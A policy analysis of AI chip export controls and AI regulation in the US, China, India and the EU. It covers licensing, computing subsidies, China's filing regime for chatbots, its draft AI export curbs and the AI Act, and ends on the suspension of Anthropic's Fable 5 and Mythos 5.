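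The two sides disagree most about how sales affect China's chip industry. Beijing's import restrictions support the view that sales take business from Chinese chipmakers, because Beijing would have had less reason to restrict American chips if it expected them to do Huawei no harm. The restrictions also undermine the hope that sales will make China dependent on American chips, because Beijing can allow in just enough H200s to train Chinese models and reserve the rest of the market for domestic chips. Washington would then have given up part of its lead in computing power without gaining much influence.

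Beijing's restrictions also kept the number of H200s in China low in 2026, far below what the American quota would have allowed. This limited both the harm opponents feared and the benefits supporters had promised.

### The AI Overwatch Act

A week after the January rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for Mast's AI Overwatch Act. The bill would put the licence requirement for advanced chips into law, so that BIS could not relax it by rule. It would also let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the White House opposed the bill.

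The bill would, however, let Nvidia and AMD send the H20 and MI308 to Chinese buyers without a licence, as long as those buyers are not on a US blacklist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

Congress's power to block a licence is limited, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override. Since BIS answers to the president, most licences that reached Congress would already have presidential support. Congress has a similar power over arms sales. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the attempts to override failed.

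Earlier notice to Congress might matter more than the veto. Kessler said in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications (Shepardson and Freifeld), but by then BIS had approved most or all of the sales that later caused the outcry. If members had seen the 75,000-chip licences earlier, they could have asked about Tencent's place on the Pentagon's list before BIS decided.

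Congress would depend largely on the Commerce Department for information about an application, so it would not be a fully independent reviewer. Its members have different incentives from officials who work for the president, but they are also open to lobbying. Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had weakened several chip bills by relying on most aides' lack of technical knowledge.

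Mast again proposed language on chip exports in June 2026, in an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published. The Senate version, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, is part of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Congress must pass a defence bill every year, so a president would find the AI Overwatch Act harder to veto as part of that bill than on its own.

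## China: subsidised computing and registration before release

The Chinese government pays companies to use computing power, tells many data centres which chips to buy and decides which chatbots the public may use. Its approvals of H200 imports are part of the same policy. City and provincial governments provide many of the subsidies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, keeps a register of generative AI services. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce also proposed requiring licences to send advanced AI technology abroad.

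### Vouchers, hubs and idle chips

Many Chinese cities give AI companies computing vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting chips. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan, or about $140 million. It set aside 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for the use of other companies' models and 100 million for training data. The rules for 2026 are in *上海市经济信息化委关于组织 2026 年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a call for applications from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization. Companies that operate in the city and develop or apply large models or AI agents are eligible. The computing voucher covers rented chips but not storage or networking. The supplier must have no ownership ties to the applicant, which prevents a company from charging itself a high rent and collecting a subsidy on it.

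The central government works on a larger scale. Since 2022 its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan has steered data centres towards eight regional hubs, several of them in inland provinces with cheap electricity. In January 2025 it also started a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. By June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of computing power for AI, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, according to udn's *從「嘗鮮」漸變日常幫手 陸生成式AI用戶突破7億人* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so if the total refers to 16-bit numbers, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals

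2,185 × 10¹⁸ / (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 million H100s

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing capacity stood idle. Local governments and investors had built data centres quickly, often far from customers or with equipment that suited few of them. In July 2025, Reuters reported that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus. These reports are more than a year old, and demand has grown a great deal since.

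A country can have idle chips and still lack the computing power to train large models, because training one takes thousands of fast chips connected in one place. In November 2026 a person familiar with Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, said the capacity available in China could not replace what the company rented abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Vouchers bring more customers to underused data centres but cannot combine small, scattered clusters into a large one.

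### The domestic-chip rule

In November 2025 Reuters reported that the authorities had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide case by case on the more advanced projects, where investors had already spent the most.

Chinese chips used more electricity for the same work. The Financial Times reported the same month that the difference was 30 to 50 per cent compared with Nvidia's H20, and that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for data centres running domestic chips. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. If a domestic chip needs 40 per cent more electricity and gets the full discount, its power bill relative to the H20's is

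1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

The operator saves 30 per cent on power, which partly offsets the cost of using slower chips and rewriting software for them. The provinces raised these discounts after technology companies complained about the cost of switching, so this is a fairly clear case of one intervention leading to another. Buyers who prefer Nvidia pay the full price for power, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain a protected market.

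These chipmakers may not be able to supply it. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that China's chip industry still struggled to provide enough capacity for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. However, a cluster of 100,000 chips built entirely from Chinese technology was running by mid-2026, and the developers DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) have worked with Huawei on systems that use its chips.

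American policy is also pushing Chinese developers towards domestic chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access threatened Moonshot's overseas supply of computing power, so the company plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, as well as looking for computing power in Europe. The rule may slow Moonshot down, but it also gives Huawei and its rivals a potential customer that Beijing's subsidies had not won over.

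### How a company registers a chatbot

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A provider must complete the regulator's procedures before launch if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The measures do not apply to research, a company's internal tools or services unavailable in mainland China.

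The full procedure is called *filing*. Products built on someone else's filed model go through a lighter one, called *registration*. A company that launches its own model usually has to file the algorithm with the CAC's central office and the generative AI service with its provincial office, which *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls "dual filing". *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, traces the duty to file algorithms to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms and a 2023 regulation on synthetic media.

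Before it files the service, the company tests it. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The main tests in the 2024 document are as follows:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
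|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to a bank of at least 2,000 test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political topic, because the questions in the last test must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

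The company sends the CAC's provincial office a report on these tests, along with its question bank, blocked keywords, data-labelling rules and terms of service. Provincial officials examine the documents and test the model with their own questions. They pass successful applications to the CAC's national office, which completes each filing and publishes the service's name and filing number.

The 2022 regulation gives officials 30 working days to deal with a complete algorithm filing, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for reviewing the service itself. Applicants usually wait several months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt.

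### Products built on a filed model

A company that only calls a filed model, for example by sending users' questions to Alibaba's Qwen and displaying the answers, registers with the local office and does not need a national filing. It relies on the model owner's tests. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires products already on the market to display the name and number of the model they use.

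A company that fine-tunes a filed model, meaning it trains the model further on its own data, must however go through the full procedure. Of the 201 filed models reported in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, developers built 92 independently and made the other 109 by fine-tuning a model that had already been filed. The rule makes sense for safety, since fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, but it also discourages small companies from adapting models.

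Both routes have grown quickly. The table combines the regulator's notice with figures from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| End of | Services filed | Products registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
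| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local registrations grew faster, from 28 a month to 52. These are counts of services, and one company may have several.

### A start-up's path to revenue

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai spends 1 million yuan a month on rented chips and 1 million on everything else. It could train its chatbot in four months with Nvidia chips, but the only data centre it can afford is state-funded and must use domestic chips, so training takes five months. A voucher refunds 30 per cent of the chip rent. The start-up then waits four months for the filing number it needs to release the chatbot. During the wait it keeps its staff but rents only a few chips, so it spends 1.2 million yuan a month.

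training = 5 × (1 + 0.7) = 8.5 million yuan

waiting = 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 million yuan

The company needs 13.3 million yuan before it can charge its first customer in China. With Nvidia chips, no voucher and no filing, it would have needed 8 million. The voucher is worth 1.5 million in total, which is less than the extra month of training costs, and each further month of waiting costs most of that amount. Under these assumptions, a faster decision would help the company more than a larger subsidy.

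The start-up could earn money sooner by selling to customers outside China, since the Interim Measures would not apply. It could also give up on its own model and use one that another company has already filed. If it takes two months to build the product and one to register it, at 1.2 million yuan a month, it needs only 3.6 million yuan. Shanghai's model vouchers would cover part of the cost of using that model. The city subsidises both building a model and using another company's, but the lighter procedure favours the second, which leaves the start-up dependent on a larger company.

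### A filing or a veto?

Chinese law distinguishes a filing from a licence. The Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 does not let ministries create licences through their own rules. It also gives officials 20 working days to decide most licence applications and requires them to explain refusals. The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures as ministry rules, so calling the procedure a filing avoids these limits. A company still cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the public without a filing number, so the filing is in practice a release approval.

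The growth in filings suggests that approval is fairly predictable. The pass marks are public, hundreds of companies have met them, and even a foreign company can get through. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Local officials also have a reason to help applicants, as Beijing's government boasts of having more filed models than any other city.

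Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law, went further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that the rules offered the public little protection and mainly signalled the state's support for the industry. She warned that lenient regulators might react too late to accidents.

Critics abroad give more weight to censorship. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes an industry "already grappling with strict content controls" and a licensing regime. Officials can interpret "core socialist values" broadly. The CAC does not publish how many applications it rejects or how many companies give up, so the 1,245 listed successes could come from 1,300 applications or from 5,000.

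Officials also have more discretion than published pass marks suggest, because they can change a model's result by choosing slightly harder questions, without changing any rule. Suppose a model correctly refuses 97 per cent of the forbidden questions in its developer's own bank. On a random sample of 300 from that bank, it has about a 98 per cent chance of reaching the 95 per cent mark. If officials use less familiar questions and the model refuses only 93 per cent of those, its chance of passing falls to about 10 per cent.

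The first reading is probably right, except about timing, for a customer-service chatbot that resembles hundreds already on the list. The veto matters more for new kinds of product. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 offered human-like companionship, a category for which China issued separate rules that year, though this may just reflect how few companies applied.

Filing also differs from India's industrial licences in that the number of filings is not limited. One company's filing does not use up capacity that a rival needed, so companies gain little by collecting filing numbers and leaving them unused. The owners of filed models do earn some money from the rules, because other companies can avoid months of delay by paying to use their models, but so many models are filed that no owner can charge much for that alone.

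### Restricting foreign access

The CAC controls what people in China can use, but in 2026 other parts of the government began considering limits on foreign access. The Ministry of Commerce discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open-weight ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Two of the report's sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model good at finding software flaws, against China.

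Such limits would hurt Chinese developers, who had won users around the world by releasing their models openly. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought Beijing would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Chinese legal experts had already suggested a compromise at a roundtable in May. Under their proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file them, more advanced technologies would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or remain unreleased.

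On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control catalogue. The draft would prohibit exports of six, including software that generates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and require licences for the other 17. Consultation closed on 15 November, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI*, still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December.

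A model's weights and other core technology would need a licence if the model reached 10²⁶ operations in training, 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or a place in the global top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, since the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four had passed the parameter limit, including Kimi K3. Developers can design models to stay under that limit. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

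The top-ten test gives officials the most discretion. A model could qualify on performance, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not say which ranking to use. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the model's rank at the time of export would count, so a model that needs no licence when the developer signs a contract could need one by delivery.

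Much would also depend on how the model leaves China. The table draws on the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) and on *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or laptop | No licence |
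| On the developer's own servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | Licence |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| From weights that are already public | No licence |

The ministry says developers would receive automatic licences almost as soon as they applied. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, cites these licences as evidence that China still supports open source.

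Automatic licences for open releases may be hard to sustain. The ministry can stop a dangerous model only before its developer first publishes the weights. If every open release gets a licence automatically, a foreign buyer whom the ministry refused could download the model anyway. But if officials hold back the most capable models, the licence is no longer automatic for the companies that care about it most. The final rule could resolve this by excluding certain models from the automatic route, as the May roundtable suggested.

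A temporary duty to register exports of these technologies took effect on the day the draft appeared and covers transfers that were already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggested that officials wanted better data before settling the rules. According to an account linked to the state broadcaster, described in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered, released models openly and licensed them for use abroad by 22 October. Registration therefore took them six days at most, but both companies were prominent and the government wanted to reassure the industry at the time.

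ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology rewards companies that release large models before the rule becomes final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba nevertheless released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The draft rule may have influenced Alibaba, but a company can also earn more from a model that customers cannot download.

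Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, so it could need permission from both the Chinese and American governments to train one model. If its next model exceeds 2 trillion parameters, sending unpublished weights from China to a rented foreign data centre could require a Chinese licence. The draft provides automatic approval only for lower-risk arrangements, such as a developer's own overseas servers. The data centre may also need an American licence to keep serving Moonshot after 17 February 2027.

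## India and the European Union: public computing and conditions on AI models

India and the European Union both give AI developers cheap or free computing time and regulate the models that result. Neither has a general requirement for approval before release, though India asked for such approval for two weeks in March 2024. India's technology ministry handles both the computing programme and the regulation, while the EU splits them between a supercomputing agency and the European Commission's AI Office.

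### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion. Of this, 44 per cent is for computing capacity and 19 per cent is for developing large models, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026).

The government is setting up one AI supercomputer in Delhi, but otherwise it subsidises rentals instead of buying chips. Cloud companies bid to supply processors at stated prices. Start-ups, researchers and public agencies then apply to use them through a government portal. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that fifteen suppliers had joined by August 2026. The pool grew from about 18,000 processors in the early rounds to more than 45,000 by June 2026. That is close to the 49,900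 H100s that the American Diffusion Rule would have allowed India as a whole, although IndiaAI's pool includes older and slower chips.

The government advertises a price of 65 rupees per processor-hour, which appears to be an average across different chips. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner*, the official price list, charged 1,224 rupees an hour for a server with eight H100s in March 2026:

1,224 / 8 = 153 rupees per H100-hour

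Suppliers had bid about 150 rupees for high-end computing, so this is probably the price before any subsidy. With the standard subsidy of 40 per cent, a user would pay

153 × 0.6 ≈ 92 rupees

or roughly a dollar. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the global market rate at $2.50 to $3, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that start-ups building foundation models, which other developers can adapt to many tasks, can get a 100 per cent subsidy. If an official classifies a project as a foundation model, the start-up may therefore pay nothing for computing.

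### Who received the computing time

The Indian government had received 506 proposals for foundation models by the end of April 2025, according to its press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025). It chose 12 developers in the first two rounds and had approved 20 proposals by August 2026. The 12 include a research unit of Tech Mahindra, a large IT services company, although the bureau calls them "startups".

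Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, won the first award in April 2025. The government picked it from 67 applicants and gave it 4,096 H100s for six months, according to IndianStartupNews' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. If the chips ran constantly, they would supply

4,096 × 24 × 182.5 ≈ 17.9 million H100-hours

By about mid-2025, Sarvam had received 4,096 of the 4,423 processors that IndiaAI had allocated, and 88 per cent of the subsidies. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the programme was new and one large model needs more chips than hundreds of small projects. The government published the winners' names and the number of proposals, but neither shows how Sarvam's proposal compared with the ones it beat.

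IndiaAI has since supported many more users. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* lists 190 approved projects as of March 2026: 78 from government bodies, 76 from start-ups and other small firms, and 36 from researchers and students. These counts are a poor guide to who got the most computing time, since one project may use a thousand times as much as another.

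By August the number had reached 237, with 9.3 million processor-hours approved. That is about half of what Sarvam's chips alone could supply in six months, so the total probably leaves out some or all of the foundation-model awards. It is also small compared with the pool:

9,318,000 / 45,000 ≈ 207 hours

All the processors together could do this work in nine days. Unless the foundation-model awards are very large, much of the listed capacity must be idle or serving customers who pay full price. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) suggests that suppliers are looking for buyers outside the programme.

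Knowing how to apply may therefore matter more to small firms than a shortage of chips. In July 2026, Business Standard reported a concern that first-come, first-served allocation favours experienced applicants. An unsuccessful applicant can still lawfully rent chips at the market price, so it is better off than a firm that was refused a licence under India's old industrial controls.

The government also plans to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in connection with the computing subsidy, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. A funding round valued the company at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The full bill for Sarvam's chips was about $27 million, at 90 rupees to the dollar. The treasury could recover much of what it spent, but the government would own part of a company whose competitors ask it for chips.

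### The March 2024 advisory

On 1 March 2024, six days before the cabinet approved the mission, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology tried to introduce something close to a release approval. It sent internet platforms an advisory requiring them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label these models as fallible and report on their compliance within 15 days. In late February a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

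The advisory defined neither "under-testing" nor "unreliable". Every language model makes mistakes, so officials could have applied the advisory to any of them. It also set no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision. Start-up founders and investors objected that it would hold back small developers. Lawyers questioned whether an advisory could require a permit, since the Information Technology Act of 2000 contains no licensing scheme for AI models.

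On 4 March a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that only large platforms would need permission and that start-ups were exempt, but the advisory contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the requirements for permission and a compliance report. Platforms could now offer under-tested models if they warned users that the output might be unreliable.

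India has since relied mainly on existing law. The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI statute for now and favoured voluntary measures. In February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online platforms, which must now label synthetic audio and video and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. Neither the guidelines nor the amended rules require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

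### How Europe's AI factories allocate computer time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers with money from the EU and its participating countries, then shares out the computing time. Its AI factories combine these machines with staff who help AI developers use them. There are 19 AI factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

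Start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies can use them free of charge for innovation, while larger companies generally pay. LUMI, the AI factory in Finland, describes three routes for companies:

| Route | Processor-hours | Method of selection | Working days to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small trials | First come, first served, after a technical check | 2 |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | First come, first served | 4 |
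| Large Scale | More than 50,000 | Expert review, twice a month | 10 |

Officials have little discretion over the two smaller routes. Scientists apply separately, and reviewers judge their proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation, according to EuroHPC JU.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) caps companies at 30 per cent of EuroHPC JU's share of computing time and AI for science at 25 per cent. These caps do not guarantee small firms any time. Winners of some awards from the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, skip the evaluation and get priority. This avoids reviewing the same company twice, but it also means that one subsidy helps a firm win another.

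Free access has attracted more applicants than some machines can serve. EuroHPC JU stopped offering new Large Scale grants on LUMI's main partition and on MareNostrum 5 in Spain because of "exceptionally high demand", according to Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*. Eligible firms then had to choose another machine or wait.

### The gigafactory tender

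In July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited companies to build up to seven much larger facilities, called gigafactories. The table shows the minimum sizes and the EU's payments per site, taken from EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

| | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
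| Second phase, H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU maximum, both phases | €500 million | €1 billion |

The EU will help fund the gigafactories by buying computing time in advance, and national governments must at least match its contribution. The EU's payment cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so private investors must provide most of the money. Only a fifth of the EU's maximum contribution is firmly committed, and the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

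*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* gives the EU a share of each gigafactory's computing time in proportion to what the EU pays. Small and growing companies can use the EU's share for innovation free of charge, and the consortium can sell any time that the EU and governments have not bought.

The subsidy comes with new controls. A body of the Commission and the countries that fund a gigafactory must approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that might raise concerns about the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". Strategic interests is a broad category, so the body has wide discretion. The gigafactory must also screen the end users of any capacity it rents to large cloud companies. These conditions resemble the American remote-access rule.

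The tender also calls for infrastructure free from interference by foreign law. That will be difficult, because the Commission has arranged access to chips from AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, American companies whose exports the US government controls.

By 22 October nobody had bid, and the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission has since extended it to 30 December for large sites. Bidders often wait until the deadline, and several consortia were preparing proposals. But TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom was still wary of the economics. If few consortia bid, the subsidy will give them little rent to compete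 for.

### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to a model whether or not a public supercomputer trained it. Since August 2025, companies that provide new general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
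- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this threshold by May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

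The developer must notify the Commission about a model above the threshold but does not have to wait for approval before releasing it. The AI Office can then demand documents and test the model, and the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed other parts of the Act. It moved the start of the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to National Law Review, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus also expanded the office's enforcement role.

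### A start-up that crosses the threshold

Suppose a French start-up wants to train a model with just over 10²⁵ operations on H100s that run at 40 per cent of their rated speed. In an hour, each chip performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations

The start-up therefore needs

10²⁵ / (1.42 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 7.0 million H100-hours

At $2.50 to $3 an hour, these would cost $18 million to $21 million.

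An ordinary AI factory grant is too small. MareNostrum 5 allows a project at most 339,000 processor-hours a month, or about 4.1 million over the longest grant, which lasts a year. A bigger award is the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, whose single winner will receive up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC JU's total capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Seven million hours a year is equal to about 800 H100s running constantly, so the award would be large enough if total capacity exceeded

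800 / 0.025 = 32,000 H100s

Germany's JUPITER has the equivalent of about 24,000, and EuroHPC JU has deployed 11 other supercomputers. The winner could therefore plausibly cross the threshold.

A gigafactory would make this easier. If the EU bought 17 per cent of the time on a medium site with 25,000 chips and gave all of it to the start-up, the training would take about 69 days.

In India, Sarvam's award could have supplied about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at the same efficiency, and Indian law has no comparable threshold. The French start-up would have these duties on top of the four that apply to every general-purpose model:

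| Stage | Additional duty |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Notify the Commission |
| During development and after release | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| During development and after release | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| During development and after release | Protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack |
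| After a serious incident | Report it to the AI Office without undue delay |

The grant itself could start the two-week period, because a start-up that wins 7 million hours for one training run probably knows before the run begins that it will cross the threshold.

EuroHPC JU awards computing time, not money, so the start-up must pay its own safety testers and lawyers. If it breaks the rules, the Act allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a start-up with little revenue, the maximum fine is not far below the market value of the computing time. The start-up could avoid the additional duties by stopping training just below 10²⁵ operations, unless the Commission designated the model anyway.

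### Coordination between funders and regulators

EuroHPC JU could learn of the start-up's plans before the AI Office does, because applicants for large grants must justify the hours they request. However, the general commitments EuroHPC JU lists for users cover only acknowledging the support, contributing to publicity events and reporting on the results, with no mention of notifying the AI Office. The gigafactory tender requires projects to comply with the AI Act, but this condition applies to the consortium that builds the site. The Commission could connect the two processes fairly easily, since it sits on EuroHPC JU's governing board and runs the AI Office.

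India has no such division, but its policy was still inconsistent in March 2024. The one ministry in charge was about to receive money to help start-ups build models when it told platforms to seek permission before releasing imperfect ones. If the government takes its stake in Sarvam, it will also have a financial interest in how the ministry treats the company and its rivals.

The EU publishes more about how it selects users than India does, but its access rules show only who may apply, not how much time small firms receive. The gigafactory regulation could produce better evidence, because it requires each site's operator to report every January on how users spent the EU's computing time. The governing board must correct any significant imbalance between types of user. The first reports are still years away, because construction will not begin until 2027.

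## The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers and did not restore public access to Fable until 1 July. The department acted under export law, which the executive order had not changed.

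### Executive Order 14409

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". Most of its provisions concern cybersecurity. Anthropic's first Mythos model, released in April, was unusually good at finding software flaws, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists the model's release among the reasons for the order.

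Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to create classified tests and a voluntary framework. The NSA's director would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump worried that it would stifle innovation.

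Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits before a developer releases a new model. Section 5 preserves whatever authority the law gives federal departments. Section 3 gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role, but the department could already require export licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### The letter of 12 June

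Anthropic released both models on 9 June, before the tests or the framework existed. They share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards that block many requests about cybersecurity, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations for defensive work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

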